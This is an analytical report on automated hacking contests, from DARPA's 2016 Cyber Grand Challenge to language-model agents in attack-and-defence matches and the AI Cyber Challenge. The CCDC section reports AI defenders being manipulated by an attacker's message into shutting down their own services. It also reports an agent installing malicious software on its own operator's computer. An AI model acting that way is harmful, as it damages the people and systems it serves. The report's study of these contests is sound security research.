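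However, rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services, so the important decision was which services to patch. A team that patched one of the other 62 lost 200 points for no benefit. Rivals exploited the 20 in a total of 259 service-rounds, about 13 each. If those services ran for an average number of rounds, rivals were breaking into them about 75% of the time, far above every threshold in the table except those for very damaging patches.

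The calculation also treats the danger as constant, although most attacks started some way into a service's life and many ended when rivals dropped the target or switched to other exploits. It ignores the round or more that passed before the first patch could take effect. The machine's own exploits do not change the threshold as long as they keep hitting the same number of rivals, because they multiply the score equally with and without the patch. But in practice rivals soon patched, so an exploit scored the most in its first rounds, which was a good reason to delay the machine's own downtime.

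By the same figures, an ideal defender that never attacked anyone would have beaten Mayhem. Suppose a machine immediately noticed the first successful exploit against each of the 20 services and submitted a perfect patch. For each service, it would have lost 100 points in the round of the break-in and 200 during the downtime, or 6,000 points in total. Its final score would have been about 278,400.

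No machine came close to this, mostly because the machines could not reliably detect exploits. Team Shellphish thought the best strategy was to patch only in response to exploits, but could not find a reliable way to do it. A defending machine could detect when its programs crashed, but many crashes were unrelated to a successful exploit. Replaying the recorded traffic was also difficult, because the services behaved in complicated ways and did not respond identically the second time.

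### Rare attacks and expensive downtime

Five of the seven finalists lost points by defending, and the winner hardly patched at all. The evidence suggests that patching worked well but faced too few attacks to make up for the downtime, although the scores alone would also fit the view that patching is a losing activity when machines fight machines.

The designers, Price and colleagues, explain the scores by distinguishing between a contest in which rivals exploit many services, where it makes sense to patch in advance, and one in which they exploit few, where it is better to wait for an attack. In the final, rivals exploited few services. They add that machines that patched early had lost points for downtime on services that nobody ever attacked successfully.

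As a remedy, Price and colleagues suggest using the program authors' own proofs again, which they think would have given the machines more reason to defend. The organisers had dropped tests against those proofs for the final because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs until the proofs stopped working. Bringing the tests back would certainly have changed the value of a patch. The 62 services that no machine exploited all contained flaws that a person had shown to be exploitable, so removing one was useful, but a machine that did so lost points.

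The teams varied widely in how they judged the danger. In interviews after the final, Price and colleagues learned of one machine that usually patched only after signs of a break-in. It then kept its patches even when they had brought the service down completely, because at the last minute the team had removed the code for handling such failures. Another machine patched about half its services, whether or not anyone had exploited them. Several of the losses from patching therefore came from poor judgement or faulty software and had little to do with how well the patches blocked attacks.

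The low number of attacks was partly an accident. Nighswander, who jokes that he is biased, blames it on Mayhem's breakdown, and there is some evidence for this. Mayhem had exploited ten services by round 49, when Mechanical Phish had exploited six, but Mayhem exploited only one more in the rest of the contest. Mechanical Phish also had faults that kept it from turning many of the crashes it found into exploits.

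For patches that reduced availability by 5%, small changes would have reversed the result. Patching everything would have broken even at about 298 exploited service-rounds, 39 more than the idle machine's 259. Three more services exploited for 13 rounds each would have made up that difference, so it would be unwise to draw a general conclusion about attack and defence from this result.

The successful attacks were mostly of the simplest type. According to figures from Chris Eagle, one of the designers, quoted in Stortz's post, most of the exploited flaws were stack overflows like the one in the clinic's image server. Eagle counted only one genuine exploit of corrupted heap memory, the area from which programs claim space as they run. Every program managed this memory with custom code that the machines had never seen. In at least five of the 20 exploited services, the machines used a flaw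 that the service's author had not planted. The final therefore measured patching against attackers that could exploit about a quarter of the services, and patching would have been more valuable against better attackers.

Downtime also carried a heavy penalty. One round was about 6% of the average service's life in the contest, while the clinic loses about a thousandth of a percent of the year if it restarts its image server for five minutes. Real patches also need testing and may break something. Still, without the round of downtime, a patch with no other penalty could never have lost points, and a machine that patched each of the 82 services once would have saved up to 16,400 points, nearly half the gap between first and last place.

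Failed attacks, by contrast, were free. The scores compare attacking and patching at these prices only.

The break-in counts are a better guide to whether the defences worked, because they exclude downtime and speed penalties. Rivals broke into Xandra in 61 service-rounds, compared with the 259 calculated for a machine that did nothing. Davidson reports that a competitor got past Xandra's defences on only one service in one round, so nearly all of the break-ins must have happened on copies that Xandra had not yet protected or never protected. This is a strong result for the defence, but hardly anyone analysed rivals' patched programs, so Xandra's protection seldom faced an attack designed to defeat it.

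### The worm that returned

One service in the final re-created the flaw behind Slammer, a worm that spread around the world in about ten minutes in January 2003 and overloaded much of the internet. The flaw was a stack overflow in a Microsoft database product, and a single packet with too much data for a 64-byte space could trigger it. Cromulence, the company that wrote the contest version, rated the flaw easy to find, prove and patch. The archive at MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists every exploit the machines launched against the service.

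The first attacks on this service came in round 3. Xandra's exploit worked against all six rivals. Rubeus's worked against two and failed against four, although none of those four had yet installed a defence. Mayhem and Jima also attacked all their rivals and failed every time. According to Lunge Technology, the first successful exploits of the day had come only one round earlier, against two other services.

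According to notes by Lunge Technology, Rubeus, Xandra and Crspy replaced their programs in round 4, and Rubeus and Xandra also installed new network filters. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish now had working exploits, and Galactica had them by round 5 and Crspy by round 6, but by then there was little left to attack. Xandra's hits fell from six in round 3 to four, then two, then one. From round 6, about 17 minutes after the first break-in, six of the seven machines had defences that stopped nearly every attack.

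Jima was the exception. Rivals broke into its copy in every round from 3 to 26, and from round 6 onwards all six did so. Jima also attacked in all those rounds but never succeeded. It lost 2,400 points to the break-ins. If it had submitted a good patch in round 3, it would have lost only 300 points, 100 in that round and 200 during the downtime, because later attacks would have been harmless. Patching a flaw this easy to exploit was obviously right, even with the contest's penalty for downtime.

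The only breach of Xandra's defences also happened here, when an exploit from Mayhem got through in round 9. Mayhem attacked again in the next round but failed, and it never got through afterwards.

It is unclear how many machines found this flaw on their own. The machines had access to the exploits in their incoming traffic, and Jordan Wiens, who helped analyse the final for the *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017), confirmed in the discussion of the video that machines replayed attacks they had received. Four of the six successful attackers scored their first hits only after Xandra's exploit had reached them. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, Aitel (2017) complained that replaying attacks spoiled the data, because a machine's own discoveries could no longer be separated from attacks it had received. The counts of exploited services therefore overstate how many flaws each machine discovered.

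But copying had limits. Lunge Technology's archive page on Rubeus lists 15 services on which rivals broke into that machine. For seven of those services, only one rival succeeded. The other machines either failed to recognise those exploits in their traffic or never received them.

Wiens also described a longer exchange between two machines, in a message preserved in Aitel's thread. One machine exploited a stack overflow and disguised the address of the secret memory it was reading. The other submitted a patch as quickly as the rules allowed, which stopped the program from running data on the stack as code. The attacker then built a new exploit from fragments of the program's own code. This exploit got around the protection but sent the secret memory's address over the network undisguised. The defender added a network filter that blocked the first few bytes of that address, and the attack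 stopped working.

This is the closest thing in the records to the contest DARPA had imagined, with each side adapting to the other. It also suggests that attackers could sometimes defeat general hardening, though Xandra's record alone might make one doubt that. Wiens was careful not to claim that the machines had understood each other's moves. The analysts could observe only the machines' inputs and outputs, and some teams could not explain afterwards why their own machines had acted as they did.

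## Machines against human teams, and AI agents on both sides of a contest

The day after winning the machine final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag final against 14 teams of people. CTFtime, which keeps records of hacking contests, dates the event to 5–7 August 2016 and lists it as attack-and-defence, the same type as the machine final. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, according to LegitBS, which ran the contest. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, a Carnegie Mellon University team called PPP, had 113,555.

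Brumley, who ran the company behind Mayhem and also mentored PPP, writes that the machine was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. These positions may come from faulty scores, because LegitBS's system failed to rerun exploits in later rounds and the group had to recalculate the results afterwards. Mayhem's final total, 63% of the winner's, probably also overstates how well it played, because the contest borrowed the machine final's format, in which a service earned points just by staying up.

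### What the machine did well and badly

The organisers had redesigned their contest so that a machine could play. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* explains that every service would be a program for DECREE, the simplified operating system from the machine contest, and that all teams would get the interfaces the machines had used. DECREE was unfamiliar to the human players. In an interview with Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which Mayhem's makers produce, a PPP player called Eyre recalls having to learn the system and build new tools for it.

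Nobody had a proper chance to test Mayhem on the contest network, because DARPA feared that details of its own version would leak and LegitBS had to write a separate one. The new version swapped sender and receiver in the records of network traffic, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players noticed the error and read the records the other way round. Mayhem could not interpret them until Alex Rebert, who led its team, spent much of a night changing its software, after which it found a few more crashes. The rules allowed this help, so the final score partly reflects human work.

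The programs were also fewer and harder. PPP's captain, who had worked on Mayhem for two years, remembers a dozen or fewer, all very difficult, whereas the machine final had 82, many of them easy. A machine that can search many programs at once gains little when there are so few. The people Vamosi interviewed had ties to Mayhem or PPP, and some to both, so they had reason to stress Mayhem's bad luck. Davidson, whose machine had come second to Mayhem, said more bluntly that human teams "easily" beat these systems. Michael Walker, who ran the programme at DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that he wanted to give machines a league of their own first, as the all-machine chess tournament of 1970 had done.

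Brumley credits people with abstraction, creativity and intuition about where to look, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. His example of creativity is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns something about a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A machine will never find a timing attack unless somebody programs it to look for them, but then it can check every program in the world.

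The best example of precision comes from PPP's players. They had found a flaw that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place. It could crash the service, but using it to take over the service looked tedious, and George Hotz, a well-known hacker on the team, was still working on that when Mayhem's exploit for the same flaw arrived. The exploit changed the last byte of a stored address so that the program restored the wrong variables, which opened a second way in.

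Some teams, including PPP, copied Mayhem's patches and ran them as their own because they trusted that a machine's patches wouldn't contain a hidden back door. No competitor had copied a patch in the machine final. Another team ran its own Cyber Grand Challenge machine alongside its human players and finished tenth. Rebert points out that one can't tell whether the points came from the people or the machine, so the result is little evidence of how well the combination works.

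### AI agents attacking and defending the same machines

Nine years later, language-model agents made a more controlled comparison possible. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, asked whether these agents are better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, using CAI, an open-source toolkit for security agents that several of them develop at the company Alias Robotics.

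In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with several flaws. Each team ran two agents at once, one to attack the rival's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The defender started with the administrator's password to its machine, while the attacker got only a network address. A team could earn 300 points by capturing two flags and up to 200 by keeping its services available.

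Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, most often because neither side captured anything and all services stayed up. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. In one, the attacking agent found a password in a file that anyone could download, logged in with it, then took full control of the machine. Its team won 350 to 100 despite losing 150 of its 200 availability points.

Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at attacking and 46 at defending. Attackers got into the rival's machine in 13 attempts (28%). The defenders' success rate depends on how success is defined. The first three rows below are the study's own measures, and the last two follow from its table of match results.

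| What counts as a successful defence | Successes out of 46 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54% | 40–68% |
| Fixed a flaw, with full availability | 11 | 24% | 14–38% |
| Fixed a flaw, with full availability and no intrusion | 7 | 15% | 8–28% |
| No intrusion, whatever else happened | 33 | 72% | 58–83% |
| No intrusion and full availability, patched or not | 18 | 39% | 26–54% |

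Defence wins by almost two to one on the first measure and loses by about the same margin on the third. The third measures what an owner would want, but it is a poor comparison for the attackers' 13 successes. In 26 of the 46 cases nobody broke in and the defender still failed the test, because it had fixed nothing or had lost some availability, so 13 against 7 doesn't mean that attackers won twice as often. The fourth measure has the opposite fault, since it credits the defender whenever the attacker was incompetent.

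The match results also show little evidence that patching kept attackers out. They broke into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones. This doesn't show that the patches were useless, because some break-ins may have happened before the patch, and an obvious flaw is easy both to fix and to exploit. Patched machines were also less often fully available (11 of 25, compared with 14 of 21 unpatched machines), though this difference could be due to chance. Of the 18 machines that stayed fully available and were not broken into, 11 had received no patch. Similarly, a machine that did nothing in the 2016 contest would have placed third.

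Some defenders clearly did harm. Balassone and colleagues report that defenders often changed settings unrelated to a flaw, such as those for remote login. In the last match, both teams patched and neither broke in, yet one team kept none of its 200 availability points and the other kept only 50.

### Whether 46 attempts are enough

The gap between patching and breaking in is probably real for this set-up. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The gap is less clearly a measure of skill, because a defender with the administrator's password scored by fixing any one flaw, while an attacker had to find a flaw from outside and exploit it.

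For the two stricter measures, the study found no significant difference from the attackers' rate (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21) and calls the result near-parity. But the sample is far too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that the rates are close. For patching with full availability, the 95% interval runs from a 14-percentage-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. With the ban on intrusions added, it runs from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack.

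A standard power calculation leads to the same conclusion. With 46 attempts a side, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were about as wide as 28% against 57%. To detect a gap of 28% against 24%, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,600 attempts a side. They could not have continued anyway, because Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025.

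The attempts weren't fully independent either, since both teams in a match faced the same flaws. The study treats them as independent and calls this the cautious choice, which is wrong when comparing attack with complete defence. An intrusion on a machine rules out a complete defence of it, and the difference between two mutually exclusive outcomes varies more than it would if they were independent.

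People also had to step in when agents went off track or could not set up a connection to a machine they had broken into. Fifteen minutes was probably too short for many multi-stage attacks. The study ends by urging defenders to adopt CAI, its authors' own product. It establishes only that this model did not show a large attacking advantage in short matches where both sides started together. A follow-up from the same project, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), ran 20-minute matches on ten machines, but it set one model against another, so its results compare models rather than attack with defence.

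### AI defenders against student teams

Trials of machines against people have mostly tested defence. In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a network like a company's running and carry out business tasks while experienced hackers attack them. The teams do not attack each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered AI teams in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Event | Place of the AI team |
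|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2025 | Western regional qualifier | 10th of 28 |
| 28 March 2025 | Western regional final | 6th of 9 |
| 27–28 March 2026 | Western regional final | 5th of 9 |
| April 2026 | National final | 7th of 11 |

The first result is the weakest evidence because the attackers went easier on Claude than on the students. The AI team also had no physical devices, such as cameras, to defend at either regional final. The national result may be the best of the four despite the lower place, because nearly all the opponents had qualified by winning a regional contest.

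Anthropic's account of 2025 includes failures that no student would have had. One server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the text of the animation filled Claude's working memory. The system summarised the memory's contents and started a new copy of Claude, which had lost track of its task. At the qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into philosophical musing and stopped working.

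By 2026 both attackers and defenders had AI agents. The fullest account of that year's regional final is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* by qweary (2026), one of the attackers, who had built an attacking tool on Claude. The defending AI team ran 30 to 40 agents but kept fewer services up than most of the student teams. By qweary's guess, it answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, though the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete. It may therefore have placed fifth more because of how many business tasks it answered than because of its security.

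The attackers also found a weakness peculiar to AI defenders. They sent the AI team a message hinting that some of its own services and files were not what they seemed. Just afterwards, another attacker knocked out the team's router. As services came back, the agents began to shut them down again, apparently as part of a hunt for intruders, and took a good while to recover. qweary blames the message, but the router failed so soon afterwards that the cause is uncertain.

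On the attacking side, qweary reports submitting more than 30 successful findings on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event previously. These figures cover one person using a tool they built, at an event with a much larger network than earlier ones. Four student attackers used the tool and four did not, but qweary gives no figures for comparing the two groups.

The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the national final, where Anthropic fielded up to 32 agents against student teams of eight. Two veteran hackers attacked the AI team and left much of the work to Claude. While one of them was out getting lunch, an agent noticed newly installed software, broke in with its default password and shared the password with other agents. An agent working for a third attacker installed malicious software on that attacker's own computer to study it.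 The AI team's seventh place is only a rough measure of how its defence compared with the students', because different people attacked the student teams. It is an even rougher measure of attack against defence, because skilled people chose the targets and supervised the attacking agents.

### Contests that measure attack alone

Most other results come from puzzle contests, in which teams solve fixed challenges and have nothing to defend. AI systems have worked quickly in these contests but have not solved every challenge. In spring 2025 Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest for people and AI systems. It then solved none in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. In June it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of a contest for technology companies and only two more over the next two days.

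*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the CAI project, declared puzzle contests "a solved game" for well-built agents and called for a move to attack-and-defence formats. The change of format is a sound idea, but it was too early to call puzzle contests solved.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that at NeuroGrid, a contest in November 2025, a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Across all teams, those using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, though the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster.

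Unfamiliar challenges remained difficult for AI agents in 2026. *CTFusion* (2026) entered agents in contests that were still running, so no solutions could have leaked into their training data. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of an older published set, although the live ones may have been harder. 유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at Codegate, a contest held in Seoul in July.

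These placings go out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range, or simulated network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both models are far newer than the one in the 2025 study of attack and defence, so that study's success rates are now a poor guide to what AI agents could do on either side.

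## How the AI Cyber Challenge was run and how its systems worked

The AI Cyber Challenge measured repair more directly than any of these contests, because every system had to find and fix flaws in the source code of real software. The scored final opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for 142.7 hours. The seven finalists set up their systems on rented cloud servers beforehand, and DARPA then locked them out of their accounts until the round ended. If a system exceeded its budget of $85,000 for computing or $50,000 for language models, its later submissions earned no points. The systems could reach the approved models and the files needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet.

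The organisers set 48 scored challenges using 24 real open-source projects, 14 written in C and ten in Java. According to Zhang and colleagues, the projects ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads data stored in photographs, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old, published flaws but written afresh so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. Some challenges contained no planted flaws, so the only ones to find were naturally occurring.

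### Whole codebases and recent changes

In 16 of the challenges, called full scans, a system had to search an entire project, as a developer might before releasing a new version. It could report any flaw that the supplied harnesses could reach. The other 32, called delta scans, imitated the review of a proposed change. The system received the old code and the change, and only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted. An exposed flaw could be in the old code, such as a faulty routine that the program had never used until a new setting switched it on.

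*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the builders' account of the winning system, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan. A system might have to work on up to eight challenges at once.

The two tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so a system could read all of the new code closely, which it could not do with the millions of lines in Wireshark. Of the 63 planted flaws, 30 were in delta scans, so the contest's results partly reflect what a system can do when it is told where to look. Maintainers have this advantage when they review a change, as does any attacker who follows a public project's updates.

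A system could have found many planted flaws by comparing the challenge with the public version of the project. DARPA banned this, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style.

During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 alerts of the kind that static analysis tools produce. These tools examine code without running it and often raise false alarms. Eight of the alerts described real flaws, and the systems earned points for telling them apart from the five that did not.

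### How the points favoured patches

DARPA calculated the score for each challenge as follows:

Score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + alert assessments + bundles)

A proof submitted immediately earned 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct assessment of an alert 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A bundle stated that several submissions concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to an alert, for a maximum of 7. An incorrect bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues put the largest possible loss at 7, but DARPA's formula removes the alert bonus from an incorrect bundle, which would limit the loss to 4.

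Suppose a change to the clinic's image server removes the check on the name's length, and a system has six hours to examine the change. The system proves the flaw exists after an hour and a half and submits a patch after three hours. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.

| What the system submits | Proof | Patch | Bundle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
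| Proof only | 1.75 | – | – | 1.75 |
| Patch only | – | 4.50 | – | 4.50 |
| Proof and patch, not linked | 1.75 | 4.50 | – | 6.25 |
| Proof and patch, linked | 1.75 | 4.50 | 3.13 | 9.38 |

A system that proved five flaws this quickly and patched none would earn 8.75 points, less than it would for proving, patching and linking a single flaw. A correct patch submitted at the deadline earned 3 points, more than the fastest proof. The organisers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save. That aim is sensible, but the weights make the final ranking a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The incentives were the reverse of those in 2016, when a machine lost 200 points by patching a service that nobody attacked.

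The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of a system's submissions on that challenge that were correct. A system with half of its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its points, while one with three quarters wrong lost 32%. Proofs that did not reproduce a crash, patches that fixed nothing and duplicate patches all counted as errors. Duplicate proofs did not. Patches that failed the functional tests were also not counted as errors, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

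To score, a patch had to stop every known crash input for at least one flaw, including inputs from rival teams. The organisers also reviewed patches by hand and banned what they called "superman defenses", which hide a problem in an unrealistic way. In DARPA's example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but no maintainer would accept that patch.

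### Missing attackers and missing users

Teams did not attack each other's patches directly. Trail of Bits planned to submit crash inputs that might defeat other teams' patches, but its system had to choose the inputs without seeing those patches. A real attacker can study a published patch and design an input to get around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest let systems attack each other's patches.

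A crash earned full points, so a bug that stopped the clinic's server would have scored the same as one that let an intruder take it over. The organisers did not deploy the patches, and they tested each one separately against the original code, so two patches that worked alone could have conflicted when combined. The speed of a patched program did not affect the score, though DARPA considered giving unscored recognition for patches that barely slowed a program down.

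Five additional, unscored challenges came without harnesses, so a system would have had to write its own before it could feed inputs to the code. Developers would often face this task, but the scored challenges did not require it, which made the systems look more self-sufficient than they would be on an unfamiliar project.

### What the organisers changed after the semifinal

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required every patch in the August 2024 semifinal to carry an identifier for the flaw it fixed. The scoring server issued this identifier only after accepting a proof of the flaw from the same team. The proof also had to name the sanitizer that would detect the flaw and the exact code change that had introduced it. Because a system earned nothing for a patch unless it had first proved the flaw, the scores would not have allowed a fair comparison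 between finding flaws and fixing them.

Zhang and colleagues count this as one of the semifinal's two design faults, because it held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. In the final, teams could submit a patch by itself, but only three of the seven systems ever tried to patch a flaw they had not proved. The other four still depended on their own discoveries, so even the final could not fully separate skill at patching from skill at finding flaws.

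The other fault was that each project took too much engineering to adapt to the contest. For the final, the organisers switched to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and has a standard way to build them and write harnesses for them. This brought the contest closer to real practice, since many projects already used the service.

The organisers also gave teams much more freedom in the final. In the semifinal, each system ran on three servers with 64 virtual processor cores apiece, and teams could not use language models they had trained themselves. In the final, teams managed their own cloud systems and could use custom models if they published them. In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits welcomed the longer time limits, which allowed more fuzzing and more thorough tests of patches.

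Three unscored practice rounds preceded the final. The first, in April 2025, had two challenges with 48 hours for each. The third, in June, had 30 challenges and the same short deadlines as the final. Teams needed these rounds because nobody could restart a system or correct a setting once the final began.

### From a code change to a patch

All seven systems followed roughly the same sequence. Given the altered image server, for example, a system would first build the program with a sanitizer and start many fuzzers in parallel. Five teams supplied their fuzzers with starting inputs, using test files they had gathered from public collections before the contest.

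In six of the systems, a language model also reads the harness and writes a Python script that produces suitable inputs. For the clinic's server, the script would generate image files with the correct four-byte marker and names of various lengths. The fuzzers then alter these files. If the fuzzers still cannot get past a condition in the code, four of the systems can give a model the relevant lines and prompt it for an input that meets the condition.

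Symbolic execution did this job for the leading machines in 2016. Zhang and colleagues list only one finalist, Atlantis, that still used it to help its fuzzers.

Meanwhile, most of the systems search for the flaw by reading the code. Static analysis tools and language models list suspicious places, such as the loop that now copies a name without checking its length. Many of these suspicions are wrong, so the system has to filter them before spending money to investigate. Theori's system used the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as a cheap measure of confidence. Shellphish and Lacrosse combined weighted votes from several tools and models.

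An agent then tries to build an input that triggers the suspected flaw. It can run the program, inspect it with a debugger and see which lines of code an input reached. Three teams each split this job between two agents. One worked out how to reach the suspect loop, and the other worked out what input would trigger the flaw there, in this case a name longer than 64 bytes.

The fuzzers and agents also help each other. If an agent produces a file that reaches the loop but does not crash the program, the fuzzers can try thousands of variations of it. In three of the systems, agents could also start from an input that a fuzzer had used to reach the right place without causing a crash.

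When an input causes a crash, the system runs the input again to confirm the crash and submits the proof immediately, since waiting loses points. It then has to decide whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Most teams compared the lists of functions that were running at the moment of each crash, but different flaws can produce very similar lists.

A model writes the patch after receiving the crash report and searching the surrounding code. Four of the systems had a separate step to identify the cause, because a program often crashes at a different line from the one that contains the bug. For example, the overflow might cause a crash only when the server later uses the damaged memory, in a routine that has no bug.

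The system applied the patch, rebuilt the program and replayed the crash input. Nearly all systems also ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the model received the error and tried again. Most systems then tested a successful patch against additional crash inputs before submitting it. Shellphish and the Fuzzing Brain team also briefly fuzzed the patched program, which might reveal that a second route to the overflow was still open.

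To avoid penalties for duplicates, four of the systems calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash. Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting so that it had more candidates to choose from, while Atlantis and Buttercup submitted at once. Finally, the system bundled the patch with its proof, which was usually easy because it had written the patch in response to the crash that proof caused.

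### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The top three systems organised this work very differently. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won with Atlantis. Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup, and the security company Theori came third with RoboDuck.

| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising idea | Many independent methods | Fixed workflows, with models at selected steps | Agents working through a list of suspected flaws |
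| Finding flaws | Several kinds of fuzzer, symbolic execution and agents | Fuzzers with model-written inputs, and an agent that builds crash inputs | Models and static analysis suggest flaws, agents try to trigger them, and fuzzers run alongside |
| Writing patches | Eight agents of different designs | Four agents in a set order | A main agent that can question a second agent about the code |
| Patches without a proof | Switched off | None | Yes, in limited numbers |

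Team Atlanta would include in its system, Atlantis, any method that found something the others missed. Atlantis had one set of tools for C, one for Java and one for both, and the three shared useful inputs. Kim and colleagues report that they reserved about 74% of the language-model budget for finding flaws and 25% for patching, even though a patch earned three times as many points as proof of a flaw. Atlantis had to find a flaw before it could patch it, which helps explain the split.

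The Atlantis team planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each full scan and 3,000 on each delta scan, which had half the time limit. The organisers persuaded Anthropic to raise its usage limits more than fourfold so that the finalists could work on many challenges at once.

Trail of Bits took a more economical approach. Its engineers broke the work into small, well-defined steps and used ordinary software wherever possible. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-priced model was good enough for a narrow task. When their system, Buttercup, wrote a patch, one agent identified the cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the code, and a fourth examined any failure and suggested changes. This kind of system is easier to predict, but its engineers have to foresee the steps needed to handle a flaw.

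Theori left more of these decisions to the models. Static analysis could give RoboDuck thousands of possible flaws, which its agents narrowed down, tried to trigger and wrote patches for. RoboDuck also used the list to check the organisers' alerts. If an alert matched nothing on the list, RoboDuck reported the alert as false, then revised its report if new evidence appeared. Atlantis and Buttercup confirmed an alert only when it matched a crash they had found, so they had no way to reject a false one.

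The other four finalists' systems varied widely. The Fuzzing Brain team wrote over 90% of its system with AI assistance and gave it 23 strategies, each in its own short program. Shellphish, which had placed third in 2016 with Mechanical Phish, returned with a system of 53 components. 42-b3yond-6ug's system relied mainly on fuzzing and tried 16 configurations of a single patching agent. Lacrosse updated a system that was almost ten years old.

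Zhang and colleagues based these descriptions on the code each team submitted, and at least two experts checked each description. Some of the authors had built Atlantis, and others came from two rival teams or from the organisers. Zhang and colleagues did not test the components separately under equal conditions, so Atlantis's win is only weak evidence that combining many methods is the best design. It could also have won because it was more reliable or its team was larger.

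### Running several patching agents together

The patching part of Atlantis is the best documented. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central coordinator and four workers, each of which tries one agent after another. One agent kept fetching more code between attempts. Another first worked out which properties of the program a patch had to preserve, and a third alternated between analysing the flaw, editing the code and evaluating the result. Two others were existing open-source coding agents.

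PatchIsland accepted the first patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the tests. This could easily have favoured the worst agents, because the fastest ones tended to delete a function or make it return early, and such a patch may pass if the project has few tests. The team therefore ran the agents with the best record first, and the others only if those failed. It also ran agents in parallel on different companies' models, so that one company's usage limit would not stop them all.

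Using several different agents added little to the number of flaws the team could patch. In a later experiment, the team ran five of its agents five times each on 92 flaws planted for the contest. The two best agents each produced a passing patch for 84 flaws, and all five together did so for 87. A better reason to use several agents is that they rarely fail at the same time. During the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool would not start, and another hit a usage limit, but the rest kept producing patches.

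The coordinator had no such backup. One challenge used systemd, a set of programs that starts and manages services on Linux. Its files included a link to a file that did not exist, and the coordinator stopped when it tried to read the link's date. As a result, none of the agents could patch the three planted flaws Atlantis had already found there.

PatchIsland also used its patches to recognise duplicate crashes. When a new crash arrived, it replayed the crashing input on the programs it had already patched. If an existing patch stopped the crash, PatchIsland treated the crash as a duplicate and did no further work on it. When it produced a new patch, it checked whether that patch also stopped the crashes behind an older patch and, if so, merged the two.

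This works well if the patches are correct. In shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship, the code that read the words "true", "false" and "null" contained the same mistake three times. Atlantis found a crash only for "true", but its patch corrected all three. The organisers counted three flaws, but a maintainer might reasonably count one, so the totals of flaws found and fixed depend partly on how they are counted.

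An incorrect patch can cause this method to mistake separate faults for duplicates. In one case, PatchIsland wrapped a faulty text-reading routine in code that caught the error and returned nothing, which stopped the crash without fixing the fault. Such a patch could also stop crashes caused by other faults in the same routine, and PatchIsland would then discard those crashes as duplicates. The team checked three crashes that incorrect patches had removed and found that all three were duplicates, but three cases are too few to rule the problem out.

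### Patching a flaw that nobody has triggered

Some flaws are easy to recognise in the code but very hard to trigger. If the clinic's server encrypted its image files, a model might notice the missing length check at once but fail to construct a valid encrypted file with an overlong name. RoboDuck, the Fuzzing Brain team's system and Lacrosse could all submit a patch even when they had no input that triggered the flaw.

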